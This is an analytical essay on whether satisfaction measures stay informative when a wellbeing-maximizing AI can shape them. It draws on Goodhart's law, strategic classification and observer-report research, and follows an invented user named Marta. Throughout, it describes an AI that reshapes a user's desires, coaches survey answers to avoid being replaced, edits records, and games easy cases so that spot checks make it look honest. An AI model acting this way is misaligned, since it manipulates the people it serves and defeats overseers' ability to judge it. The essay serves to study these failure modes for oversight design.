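# Whether signs of satisfaction stay informative when the AI being judged can shape them

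## The unused undo option and the four further signals

A wellbeing-maximizing AI chooses its actions to make human wellbeing, as somebody measures or models it, as high as possible. Researchers have built some of the parts. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a section of an online textbook, describes models that learn from people's ratings of short written scenarios and then score each possible action for its effect on wellbeing. For example, touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger scores −6. An AI that consults such a model can avoid harmful actions, but it can also try to raise the score by influencing people. It might find company for a lonely man, or persuade him that he doesn't want any. Whoever oversees the system then has to judge whether the people in its care are satisfied or have only lost the wish to object.

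In an invented case, Marta is fifty-one and keeps the books for a printing firm. For years she wanted to leave the job and move nearer her sister, and she fought the town council over a bus line it had cut. She played viola in an amateur orchestra and quarrelled with half its members. Her AI assistant, whose makers built it to raise her wellbeing, spent a year of daily conversations getting her to care less about all this. She is now content, though she still has the job and the bus line is still gone. She knows what the assistant did and could get her old outlook back with a single request, but in eight months she has not asked.

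The unused undo option is the fact that Marta could reverse the AI's intervention but has not done so. A shopkeeper can treat an unreturned coat as mild evidence of a happy customer, because the coat did not change the customer's taste in coats. But the AI did change the mind that would have to decide to go back, including Marta's wish for a different life. She may be leaving the option alone because her life is good. She may also be in a state of induced inertia, in which a person does not object or reverse the intervention because it removed the wish to, whether or not their life is better. Reminders and a more prominent undo button would rule out forgetfulness and inconvenience as explanations, but not inertia. Marta's overseers would learn much more from a request to have her old outlook back than they do from her silence.

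So they look for secondary signals, meaning evidence of satisfaction other than the unused undo option. Four are common. An observer report, which psychologists call an informant report, is a judgment of someone's wellbeing by a person who knows her. Marta's sister could give one, since she remembers Marta from before and the assistant spent its year on Marta, not on her. Breadth of activity is the range of things Marta does with her weeks, used on the assumption that someone who has merely stopped wanting things will do fewer of them. Consistency with past values compares her present life with what she cared about before the assistant arrived. In a confidential report, Marta answers questions about her life anonymously, so she has no reason to sound cheerful out of politeness or fear.

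### What it would mean for Marta to be satisfied

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing, or what is ultimately good for a person, into three families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* lists them as hedonist, desire and objective list theories, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit in 1984. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) gives the standard hedonist view that wellbeing is a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. On this view, Marta is doing well if her days feel good. Desire theorists hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, so their answer depends on which of Marta's desires count. Her life fulfils her modest present desires but not the ones she gave up. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes Parfit as referring to the fulfilment of a person's desires throughout his life, which is some reason to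 count the old ones too. On an objective list theory, several goods count, perhaps including pleasure but also such things as knowledge, love and friendship, even for someone who has stopped caring about them. If Marta has let her friendships go, she is worse off in that respect even if she doesn't mind.

Surveys mostly follow a fourth idea, that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life as a whole. *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2023) discusses this view, which is more prominent outside philosophy than in it. The usual question, as worded in Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics*, is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Marta would say nine out of ten. A year and a half ago she would have said four, though her job was much the same and she lived in the same town.

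The answer moved because she did, and this is awkward for any theory that lets the person set the standard. The forum discussion of *Life satisfaction and its discontents* works through the example of addiction. If every desire counts, an addict with a reliable supply may be better off for being addicted, since he has strong cravings and satisfies them all. One repair is to count only global desires, the ones people have about how their lives go overall, and few people who think about their whole lives want an addiction in them. But a person can still do well by this standard by adjusting the global desires until life meets them, a problem that goes there by the name of automaximisation. An AI could do the adjusting for her. (The same thing happens without any AI, when people's wants shrink to fit what they can get; philosophers call these adaptive preferences.)

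Hedonists have a good reply to anyone who finds Marta's case sinister. They hold that wellbeing is pleasure, so if she feels more content, she is better off, however the change came about. We don't think less of a patient's relief because it came from a psychiatrist rather than a better job. On this view, the assistant did not commit fraud by changing Marta. It would mislead her overseers only if it falsified the record, for example by entering a nine when she felt like a four.

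The standard objection to hedonism is wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, by electrode or drug, while nothing else in the life changes. A powerful AI told to increase happiness might do this to everybody, and most people dislike the idea. The AI Safety Book offers objective lists as one way out, with autonomy, the freedom to shape one's own life, as a plausible entry. It also notes that if autonomy and happiness can override every other good, it is unclear how much variety the list has left. A convinced hedonist can in any case dismiss the dislike of wireheading as squeamishness. Hedonism provides a better reason for caution, because lacking the wish to go back is not a pleasure. Someone who has lost her restlessness may feel pleasantly at ease or may feel very little, and either way she will not use the undo option. A hedonist overseer therefore needs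 further evidence as much as anyone does, though only about what Marta feels and not about how she came to feel it.

### Goodhart's law

All such evidence is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once someone optimizes for it. Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and the term now covers several different effects. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of them.

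Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores also selects for luck. An AI that copies whatever it did for its highest-scoring users will partly be copying what it did for people who happened to be in a good mood on the day of the survey. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. If true wellbeing and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally across people, someone who scores ten points above average has an expected wellbeing only five points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant say that every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nonetheless ranks it as the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount high scores accordingly.

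Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure to values where its old relation to what it measures no longer holds. Among ordinary people, a life satisfaction score of seven may go with a good life, but nobody has studied people who report ten out of ten every week for years. Discounting such scores doesn't help, because the data for setting the discount come from the ordinary range.

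In causal Goodhart, the optimizer's own action breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track. For example, cheerful people call their friends a lot, but if an AI nags Marta into calling hers, she makes more calls without becoming more cheerful.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. An example is an assistant that coaches Marta the evening before her survey because it expects its makers to replace it if the survey goes badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied what happens when a system optimizes hard against a learned stand-in for the true score, excluded this form on the grounds that its models at the time were not powerful enough to manipulate the stand-in. It also warned that its results might not hold for models that were.

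A wellbeing-maximizing AI can fill either role in this scheme. If its makers tell it to raise the survey score, the AI is optimizing the measure, and the causal form applies. If they use the score to decide whether to reward, retrain or retire it, the makers are optimizing and the AI is the second party, responding to an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call the incentive case a cobra effect, after the story, perhaps a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

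The harm from over-optimizing a measure depends on the measure's worst errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. A long tail, in which enormous gaps are rare but not negligible, makes Goodhart's law more likely to apply, because a hard enough search will find those gaps.

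Optimizing a measure with no noise can also do damage if the measure leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. A world contains an amount x of happiness and an amount y of beauty, neither below zero, and its true value is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the optimizer maximizes happiness alone, it ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The true value then drops from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with three of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with two of each, because there was less beauty to lose.

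Neth reasonably concludes that maximizing a partial measure drives the unmeasured goods to their floor. Whether this leaves things worse than before depends on the starting point and on how low the floor is. *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* (2019) describes a government that uses life-satisfaction ratings to guide policy. If people's ratings give too little weight to the future or to the welfare of foreigners, the government may underspend on education and foreign aid. The ratings then become a worse guide to wellbeing than they were before they guided policy.

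### Three routes to a higher number

Several steps connect Marta's life to the number in her file. Her circumstances, wants and beliefs together produce some feeling or judgment, she or somebody else expresses it, and a system records it. An AI can raise the number by intervening at any point in this process.

Changing the life means improving Marta's circumstances, for example by finding her a job near her sister or helping her win back the bus line. Changing the person means altering her wants or beliefs so that her old circumstances satisfy her, as the assistant did. Changing the report means altering the record of her wants and beliefs, but not the wants and beliefs themselves. The assistant could time the survey for the morning after a concert, persuade her that "nine" is what people say when nothing much is wrong, or edit the file.

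Manheim and Garrabrant's causal diagrams help to classify these routes. Editing the file is what they call metric manipulation, in which the optimizer sets the measure directly and changes nothing else. Changing the life, when it works, raises the number by improving wellbeing itself or its causes. The middle route, changing Marta's outlook, is harder to classify. In another of their cases, the optimizer fixes a variable that lies between the goal and the measure, so the measure stops responding to the goal and can rise while the goal stays where it was. For an objective list theorist, Marta's outlook is such a variable. It used to reflect how her life was going, and the assistant has fixed it at "fine". For a hedonist, her outlook is a cause of her pleasure, so the assistant has acted on wellbeing itself. A better instrument can't settle whether the year of conversations corrupted the signal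 or improved her life, because the two theories disagree about what the instrument should measure.

One route can also lead to another. Moving to a new town brings new friends, who change what a person wants, and a woman who has learned to say "nine" every month may come to believe it.

### From a worry to a training target

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the worry in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". One of his examples contrasts improving his reported life satisfaction, which is easy, with helping him live a good life, which is hard. Trial and error works on the easy goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many forms of persuasion and keep whichever succeeds, but helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice gives no quick feedback. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search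 through far more strategies than people can. Christiano expected people to keep up for a while by improving their measures and banning the worst abuses, until the job became too complex for human reasoning.

In the comments, Carl Shulman quoted an older passage in which Christiano described an AI whose goal is to make its sensors show good things happening. The AI can improve the world or control what reaches the sensors, and control is likely to be much easier because far fewer constraints apply to a sensor's input than to the world. Christiano replied that he expected people to prevent overt tampering for a long time, because most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could spot and penalize. This reply is reasonable for an edited file but less reassuring in Marta's case, because a year of friendly conversation need not contain anything that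 looks like tampering.

Companies had begun to optimize for such measures before Christiano wrote. According to Partnership on AI, YouTube started to build user satisfaction into its recommendations around 2015, and Facebook added wellbeing metrics to its News Feed in 2017. Two papers from 2026 propose making people's longer-term wellbeing a goal of the AI itself.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want flourishing to be a primary criterion of success for AI. They would track six dimensions, from physical to planetary wellbeing, through surveys and behavioural and administrative records. They also write flourishing into the AI's objective, as R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and β approaches 1 in a future economy of abundance. Elsewhere they deny that their framework is a ready-made reward function, which is in tension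 with this equation. Their safeguards include minimum levels for each dimension, baselines from before deployment, comparison groups and confidential answers. These could well catch an AI that raised one measure by sharply lowering another. But they say almost nothing about an AI that shapes the measurements themselves, and mention resistance to "Goodhart-type proxy failure" only once, in a list of things their method attends to. Their equation for change over time makes tomorrow's flourishing equal to today's plus an effect of the AI's interventions, of institutions and of the environment. It has no separate symbol for flourishing as recorded, so the model cannot represent an AI that changed only the record.

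Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, note that chatbots learn from quick judgments of which answer people prefer, which rewards flattery. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead, as a good coach or therapist does. To measure wellbeing, they propose follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, used first for evaluation and then, where validated, as training signals. The most demanding version would compare whole conversations. It would favour those that end in less regret or greater clarity over those that end with the user wishing she had seen the problem sooner, although users also feel less regret when they never see the problem.

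Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-up answers can be biased and sparse, but reply that the present alternative, training on engagement, shapes people's lives with no audit. They also want training to set explicit bounds on manipulation. They do not discuss an assistant that learns to influence the follow-up answers, though it would have weeks of conversation to do so and a training signal that rewarded success. They answer the charge of paternalism with user choice, transparency and reversibility. The user picks the assistant's role, sees its reasons for disagreeing with her, and can override it or leave the mode. They add that defaults and framing can still steer people and that someone should audit these. But an assistant that works on a person's outlook for months can also influence whether she wants to leave, and if she stays, her overseers again have to interpret an unused undo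 option.

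## When a signal that can be shaped still carries information

Marta's assistant could influence all four of the secondary signals, but her overseers may still learn something from them. Employers likewise have reason to read CVs even though applicants polish them. A signal carries information about satisfaction if satisfied people give it more often than unsatisfied people do. An AI's influence can shrink that difference, leave it unchanged or widen it.

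### The same total from different causes

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the person is satisfied than if they are not. Suppose an AI looks after 100 people, half of whom are satisfied by whatever definition their overseers have chosen, and a survey sorts their answers into positive and negative. Of the satisfied people, 80% answer positively, and the rest answer negatively because they are having a bad week or dislike surveys. Of those who are not satisfied, 30% answer positively out of politeness or habit. The likelihood ratio of a positive answer is 80/30, or about 2.7.

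The survey gets 40 positive answers from satisfied people and 15 from the others, so 55% of all answers are positive. If Marta gave one of them, the chance that she is satisfied is 40 in 55, or 73%. Multiplying the even starting odds by the likelihood ratio of 2.7 gives the same result, as odds of 2.7 to 1. If the likelihood ratio were 1, the odds would not change, and her answer would carry no information about whether she is satisfied.

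A year later, 70% of the answers are positive. Perhaps the AI has improved people's lives, so 80 of the 100 are now satisfied and each group gives positive answers at the same rate as before. Or perhaps nobody is better off, but the AI has talked more of the unsatisfied people into positive answers, so 60% of them now give one.

| | At the start | The AI improved lives | The AI raised only the answers |
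|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied people out of 100 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Positive answers among the satisfied | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Positive answers among the others | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Positive answers in total | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive answer | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Chance that someone who answers positively is satisfied | 73% | 91% | 57% |

Overseers who look only at the total see 70% in both cases. The total would also be 70% if, for example, only 20 of the 100 people were still satisfied and 67.5% of the others answered positively, but a positive answer would then mean only a 23% chance that the person was satisfied. The total can even rise while most people's lives get worse.

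The survey in the right-hand column still carries some information. A positive answer raises the chance that a person is satisfied from 50% to 57%, and a negative answer lowers it to 33%, since 10 of the 30 people who give one are satisfied. Negative answers are harder to interpret in the middle column, where 16 of the 30 come from satisfied people because few unsatisfied people remain.

The overseers have to choose a theory of wellbeing before they can fill in the table, because the theory determines which column Marta belongs in.

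### Gaming and improvement

Computer scientists who study strategic classification ask what happens when people know that a rule will judge them and change their behaviour to suit it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a formal account of the difference between the last two columns. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use. Applicants notice this and contribute more. Whether they become better engineers depends on which way a causal arrow points:

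```
Contributions as a symptom:   skill → contributions → score
Contributions as a cause:     skill ← contributions → score
```

In the upper graph, skilled people contribute more, but contributing doesn't make them more skilled. An applicant who contributes to impress the company raises her score without becoming a better engineer, which is gaming. In the lower graph, people learn by contributing, so she raises both her skill and her score, which is improvement. Miller and colleagues measure improvement as people's average quality after they respond to the rule, minus what it would have been if they hadn't. The rule encourages improvement if the difference is positive and gaming if it is zero or negative.

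The company can't tell from its records which graph is right, because good engineers have more contributions in both. Marta's overseers have the same problem if they find that people who often see their friends tend to be more satisfied, since either could cause the other.

One might hope to avoid the problem by scoring only the causes of wellbeing and never its symptoms. This is neither as safe nor as necessary as it looks, because what people do also depends on what each action costs. Miller and colleagues describe a chain in which X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the rule scores only Z. In Marta's case, X could be evenings with friends, Y her satisfaction and Z the cheerfulness of her messages. Changing X by an amount a and Z by an amount b costs

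½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²), where C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1.

The assistant's best response is to raise Z by C₁₁ and change X by −C₁₂, which also changes Y by −C₁₂. In this example, C₁₁ = 1. If evenings with friends make cheerful messages easier to produce, C₁₂ is negative, say −0.5. An assistant that optimizes only for cheerful messages will give Marta more time with her friends, and her satisfaction rises by 0.5. If coaching her messages takes up evenings she would have spent with friends, C₁₂ might be +0.5, and her satisfaction falls by 0.5. Her messages become one unit more cheerful in both cases.

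Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must have solved a problem of causal inference along the way. Imagine a procedure that takes data and costs, and either finds such a rule or reports that none exists. Give it two linked variables, A and B, treat B as the quality of interest, and make A the only thing people can afford to change. If the procedure finds a rule, A causes B. If it reports failure, B causes A. By repeating this for every link, one learns the direction of every arrow in the graph, which observational data generally cannot reveal. (The proof assumes that some change to a cause will always improve its effect.)

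Miller and colleagues think the task may be possible despite this, because experiments can supply causal knowledge. Marta's overseers could have the assistant arrange dinners with friends for a random half of its users and compare the two halves. But they would still need a measure of satisfaction that the assistant had not shaped.

### Unequal ability to game

A signal can also lose information because some people are better at gaming it than others. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two ways. A person's natural action is what she would do if she had no reason to impress anyone, and her gaming ability determines how easily she can go beyond it. Observers see only what she does. As the stakes rise, or the signal becomes easier to manipulate, they learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

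The reason is easy to see in the equation that Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use for the observed action:

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how manipulable the signal is, and β is how strongly the observer's decision depends on it. Suppose Marta would naturally score 40 out of 100 on a satisfaction survey and her neighbour would score 60. If gaming adds 20 points to each, they score 60 and 80, and an observer who knows about the 20 points can subtract them. If gaming instead adds 30 points to Marta's score and 5 to her neighbour's, they score 70 and 65, which reverses their order. Doubling the stakes doubles the points added by gaming, so they score 100 and 70. Marta's larger lead reflects her greater gaming ability, even though her neighbour is more satisfied.

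In this model, information is lost only because gaming ability varies. If γ were the same for everyone, η could be inferred exactly from x, however high the stakes. If γ varies as much as η and is unrelated to it, and m is 1, then x accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in η, which is all of it when β is 0, half when β is 1 and a fifth when β is 2.

Frankel and Kartik then ask how much weight an observer should give to such data. A naive observer looks at data from before anyone had a reason to game, sees that x equals η, and sets β to 1. People respond by gaming, and her average squared error is then at least as large as if she had ignored the data. A more sophisticated observer re-estimates the relationship until her rule fits the data it produces, which happens at a β of about 0.68. Her squared error is then about 32% of what it would be if she ignored the data. She does better still,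 at 29%, if she commits in advance to a β of about 0.59. Once the data are in, she will want to raise β, because people have gamed less and the best weight for those data is 0.74. But if people expected her to raise it, they would game more.

This gives an overseer reason to let decisions depend less on a survey than its accuracy seems to justify, and to be careful about who else uses it. Frankel and Kartik find that showing people's actions to additional observers can leave the original observers less well informed. If Marta's insurer started to set premiums by her satisfaction score, the assistant's makers might learn less from it.

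### Higher stakes in a Brazilian exam

In Brazil, higher stakes made an exam more informative about what universities wanted to know. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies the ENEM, a national exam that the government created in 1998 to measure high schools' performance. The Ministry of Education redesigned it in 2009 so that universities could use it for admissions. Until then, Brazil's federal universities, which are free and highly selective, had set their own entrance exams. Some switched to the ENEM immediately, while others took five years or more. About 81% of federal university students come from their university's state, so the exam could matter much more to a student in one state than to a similar student in another.

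Reyes and colleagues compared changes in states whose universities adopted the exam with changes over the same years in states whose universities did not. They looked only at about 2.5 million final-year students, between 2009 and 2017, in high schools where many students took the exam regardless of admissions. They found no sign that adoption changed how many of these students took the exam or what kinds of families they came from.

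Before adoption, students at private schools scored on average 1.23 standard deviations higher than students at public schools across the four core subjects. Full adoption widened the gap by 0.11 standard deviations, or 9%. Private school students' scores rose, while public school students' scores hardly changed. For private schools that used a test preparation company's curriculum, the gap with public schools widened more, by 0.18 standard deviations. So far this is what critics of high-stakes exams would expect, since the students with the best access to preparation gained the most.

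But the scores also became better predictors of how students fared at college. Among students who enrolled, full adoption raised the correlation between the score and staying for at least three years by 0.033, from an average of 0.142. It raised the correlation between the score and finishing the programme within five years by 0.044, from 0.071. Both correlations also rose among students on the same degree programmes, so high scorers getting into better programmes can't be the whole explanation. The results for wages were inconclusive, partly because many students were still at college.

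These correlations are small. Even after the increase, the score accounted for about 3% of the variation in who stayed three years, up from 2%. Much of the new information was also about students' backgrounds. When Reyes and colleagues controlled for family characteristics and high school attended, the increases for three-year persistence and five-year completion shrank by more than 80%, though the controls explained much less of the increase for college enrolment.

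The study does not refute Frankel and Kartik, whose result concerns the natural action, which here is how a student would do on an exam she had no reason to care about. Admissions officers care more about how she will do at college, and the things that help her prepare for an exam, such as diligence or a supportive family, may help her there too. Some of the preparation may also have been improvement in Miller and colleagues' sense. Private school students pulled further ahead in all seven areas of mathematics on the exam, and across subjects, the skills with the largest gains tended to be better predictors of staying at college.

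In Marta's case, gaming ability is how easily the assistant can raise her answers, and it is unclear what this would reveal about her satisfaction. Her answers may rise easily because she trusts an assistant that has helped her, or because she is lonely and has nobody else to talk to. A student who prepares well for an exam has also at least shown that she can study. Marta can be coached without doing anything comparable, so her coached answers are weaker evidence about her than the exam result is about the student.

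### Cleaner measures and more gaming

Changes that make a survey only somewhat harder to game can make gaming more common, according to Gans and Kominers (2026) in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*. The assistant's makers might, for example, drop the questions that are easiest to coach or move the survey to a random day. Whether such changes increase gaming depends on how scores turn into rewards.

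Some markets use scores to set wages or loan terms. Employers who know that a score mostly reflects gaming will pay little for a high one, so workers gain little by inflating it. If someone makes the score somewhat less exposed to gaming, employers begin to trust it and pay more for a high one. Gans and Kominers find that such a partial reduction in exposure increases gaming exactly when gameable variation dominates the score, because trust then rises faster than exposure falls.

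A calculation much simpler than their model shows how this can happen. Suppose one unit of gaming adds g points to a score, and the variation due to gaming is g² times the variation due to quality. An employer who wants the best estimate of quality gives each point of the score a weight of 1/(1 + g²), so a unit of gaming raises the estimate by g/(1 + g²). When g is 3, this return on gaming is 0.3. Reducing g to 2 makes the score more informative about quality but raises the return to 0.4, and reducing it to 1 raises the return to 0.5. Further reductions lower the return, because quality then accounts for more of the variation than gaming does. When g is 0.5, the return is 0.4 again.

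Other markets assign ranked places by score. A university with 100 places for the 100 highest scorers fills them even if it has little faith in the test, so a cleaner test does not make a place more valuable. Gans and Kominers find that cleaning the measure never backfires here, and that average gaming falls steadily as the measure gets cleaner. They also find that gaming sometimes matches people to places better, which fits the Brazilian results, and that in those cases a perfectly clean measure is not always best.

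The makers of an assistant like Marta's could create either kind of incentive. If they reward it in proportion to its survey score, and adjust the reward by how much they trust the survey, a modest improvement in the survey could give the assistant more reason to coach. Testing several versions and keeping the one with the highest score would be closer to filling places by rank, provided the versions really compete and don't all use the same tricks.

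### When one AI shapes everyone's signals

The economic models describe many people who each game a signal for themselves and bear the burden of doing so, before an observer who understands what they are doing. A wellbeing-maximizing AI may instead be the only one gaming the signal, on behalf of thousands of people who don't know about it.

A signal can stay informative even when everybody exaggerates, if exaggerating is harder for some people than for others. Frankel and Kartik mention a standard case, going back to the economist Michael Spence, in which a strong signal is easier to send for people who have more of the trait being signaled. Those people exaggerate further than the rest, so they still send the strongest signals, and an observer can work out how much of the trait each person has. Something similar could protect a signal of satisfaction, because it probably takes more effort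 to get a cheerful answer out of an unhappy person than out of a happy one. But the extra effort has to be large enough to matter to the AI, and an AI that has found a persuasive line of talk can repeat it to a million users with almost no further effort.

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people who move up or down through a series of levels, each with its own threshold. In the model, if gaming takes little enough effort compared with real improvement, no sequence of thresholds will deter it or induce anyone to improve. With the settings in one simulation, the cut-off was 28% of the effort needed to improve. An assistant's conversations with Marta surely take less than 28% of the effort needed to find her a job near her sister. A more capable AI might also find the job more easily, so greater capability doesn't necessarily favour gaming, but it does when the effort of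 talking falls faster than the effort of helping.

An AI can also choose whichever method is easier for each person. It might find company for people who only need an introduction, and coach positive answers from people whose troubles are hard to fix, such as chronic pain or a bad marriage. Positive answers would then be least reliable for the people with the worst problems, and a check on a few easy cases would make the AI look honest.

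In Frankel and Kartik's model, a signal loses information only because gaming ability differs, so having a single gamer would help if it raised every score equally. An AI that added 20 points to everybody's score would do no harm as long as the overseers knew about the 20 points. On a scale that stops at 100, however, everyone who would naturally score 80 or more would score 100, and the differences among them would vanish. People also differ in how easily an AI can influence them and in how much time they spend with it, so the same effort by the AI would raise some scores more than others.

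The signal is less informative when an AI aims for a particular score. If it wants everyone to score 90, it adds 50 points to Marta's natural 40 and 30 points to her neighbour's 60. The gaming exactly cancels the difference in satisfaction, so the likelihood ratio is 1. People who game independently would hardly ever produce this pattern, because none of them knows or cares what the others would naturally score. An AI could produce it just by working on each person until their score is high enough.

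A larger survey does not solve the problem either. With 10,000 independent answers, chance moves a positive rate of 70% by only about half a percentage point. But if one AI has coached all 10,000 people in the same way, the error it introduces is as large as it would be with 100. (The same AI may also distort several kinds of signal at once, in which case their errors are correlated as well.)

The remaining protection is an observer who knows about the incentives and how much to discount the signal because of them. In the worked example, overseers who suspect nothing read a positive answer as a 73% chance of satisfaction. If the AI has only made the answers more positive, the true figure is 57%, so they are 16 points too optimistic. But if they assume coaching when the AI has actually improved people's lives, they estimate 57% when the true figure is 91%. They are then 34 points too pessimistic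 and may shut down an assistant that was doing what its makers hoped. Even a correct discount only keeps overseers from being fooled, and it can't restore information that the gaming has destroyed.

Frankel and Kartik's sophisticated observer works out how much to discount a signal by comparing it with the trait itself, and re-estimates as behaviour changes. Brazilian universities can do roughly this, because a few years after the exam they know who has graduated. There is no comparable record of Marta's satisfaction, so her overseers would have to check the survey against other evidence about her life. If the assistant has shaped that evidence too, the comparison will make the survey look accurate. The same problem can affect the AI's own idea of wellbeing. If it learns that idea from people's answers, the learning process is riggable, meaning that the AI can steer what it learns.

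## Reports from friends, family and other observers

Marta's sister could provide a check on the survey, but her report depends on several steps. Marta shows or mentions part of her state of mind. Her sister notices part of that, mostly on the phone, compares it with her idea of what a good life for Marta would be, and picks a number. Mistakes can occur at every step, and an AI can also influence every step.

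### What observers get right without an AI

Across 44 samples totaling 8,897 people, people's ratings of their own wellbeing correlate at 0.42 on average with ratings by people who know them, so either rating accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. Agreement is higher for older people and when several observers take part. It is lowest for unpleasant feelings, which an overseer worried about hidden misery would want to detect.

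Two people can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is not the same as accuracy. Zou, Schimmack and Gere (2013), in *The Validity of Well-Being Measures*, tried to estimate accuracy. They recruited 335 students in Toronto who lived with both parents, and had all three members of each family rate themselves and each other in separate rooms. Their statistical model counts what the raters have in common as the person's real wellbeing and the rest as error. By this estimate, about a third of the variation in a single rating is valid, and a close relative's rating is about as good as the person's own. But a person can have several observers, and averaging their ratings improves accuracy. In the model, a self-rating correlated at 0.62 with wellbeing, and an average of three observers' ratings correlated at 0.77.

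These figures depend on raters sharing no mistakes beyond those the model allows for. Zou and colleagues found that mothers' and fathers' ratings matched each other more closely than either matched the students' ratings, most likely because the parents shared a bias.

Loneliness is a harder test because it is mostly inward. In *Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?*, Mund, Maes and colleagues (2022) asked 697 German speakers, mostly students, about their loneliness and invited them to name people who could rate them too. Self-ratings and observers' ratings correlated at 0.49 to 0.61, depending on the questionnaire. In a second sample of 608 couples, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.55, and the lowest was for a single direct question about loneliness. Some of this agreement may come from friends noticing that a person is unsociable, which is easier to see than loneliness.

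However, only 160 of the 697 people had anyone who sent in a rating, and lonelier people had fewer raters (a correlation of −0.23). An overseer who relies on observers will therefore hear least about the people with the fewest friends. Zola, Condon and Revelle found in *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample* that people who sought and gave such reports were more open and agreeable than the rest of their sample.

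In most research, the people being studied choose their own observers. Leising, Erbs and Fritz (2010) examined the effects of this in *The letter of recommendation effect in informant ratings of personality*. They asked 90 people to name somebody they disliked, then had the disliked people choose observers. These observers liked them very much, described them very positively, and largely repeated what an average person says about himself. There was some evidence that observers who like a person less judge more accurately. Observers who felt they knew the person better were also more willing to say something negative.

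The bias is not uniform. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality* (de Vries, Broks and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings of 359 Dutch employees from colleagues they had chosen. The colleagues rated them as more extraverted and conscientious than they rated themselves, but as less open and less honest and humble. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* (Kim, Di Domenico and Connelly, 2019) pooled data on 33,033 people and found that self-ratings and observers' ratings had nearly the same average. This is some reassurance that observers don't flatter the person, but less that they judge independently, because observers who echoed the person would produce the same result.

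All these studies of bias concern personality, not wellbeing, but their lesson probably applies to wellbeing too. If Marta names her own observers, she will name friends. The orchestra members she used to quarrel with are best placed to report on her without favouring her.

### How much an observer learns from talk

In an experiment reported in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm* (Hall and Schmid Mast, 2007), words contributed most to observers' accuracy in guessing other people's thoughts and feelings, tone of voice came next, and the picture added least. Students argued in pairs about the most influential films of the past ten years, then watched the recording and wrote down what they had thought or felt at particular moments. Another 197 students tried to guess these thoughts and feelings from 16 short excerpts, using the full video, only the sound, a transcript or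 the silent picture. Their accuracy was low, averaging 6.87 points out of a possible 32. People tend to think that they read feelings in a face, and of 19 adults whom Hall and Schmid Mast questioned informally before the experiment, ten thought that nonverbal cues express feelings more than thoughts, while none thought the reverse.

Written guesses might favour verbal evidence, so Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009) used a sliding scale instead in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*. Eleven people talked on camera about emotional events and rated, moment by moment, how good or bad they had felt. Ninety-three observers then rated the speakers' feelings in the same way from the sound, the picture or both. Sound was again critical, especially the words. The manner of speaking matters too. According to the World Economic Forum's *Want to understand people's emotions?* (2017),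 the psychologist Michael Kraus had a synthetic voice recite a conversation between friends, and listeners judged the friends' emotions less accurately than in any other version.

These were strangers judging short recordings, whereas a sister has decades of context. But much of that context is also what Marta has told her. Her sister knows that Marta hated the job because Marta used to say so on Sundays, and now believes that Marta has accepted it because the complaints have stopped. The assistant didn't have to approach her sister to change what she hears, because it changed Marta. Marta means what she says, so there is no insincerity in her voice for her sister to notice.

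An observer's report therefore protects much better against an AI that changes what people report than against one that changes the people themselves. If the assistant had only coached Marta's survey answers, for example, her sister would still hear about the bus line, but if it had changed Marta herself, there would be nothing to overhear. Suppose, with invented figures, that sisters say "she's doing well" about 80% of satisfied people, 30% of miserable people who tell the survey otherwise, and 70% of people in a state of induced inertia whose lives are no better. The likelihood ratio of the report is then 2.7 for telling satisfaction from concealed misery, but only 1.1 for telling it from inertia.

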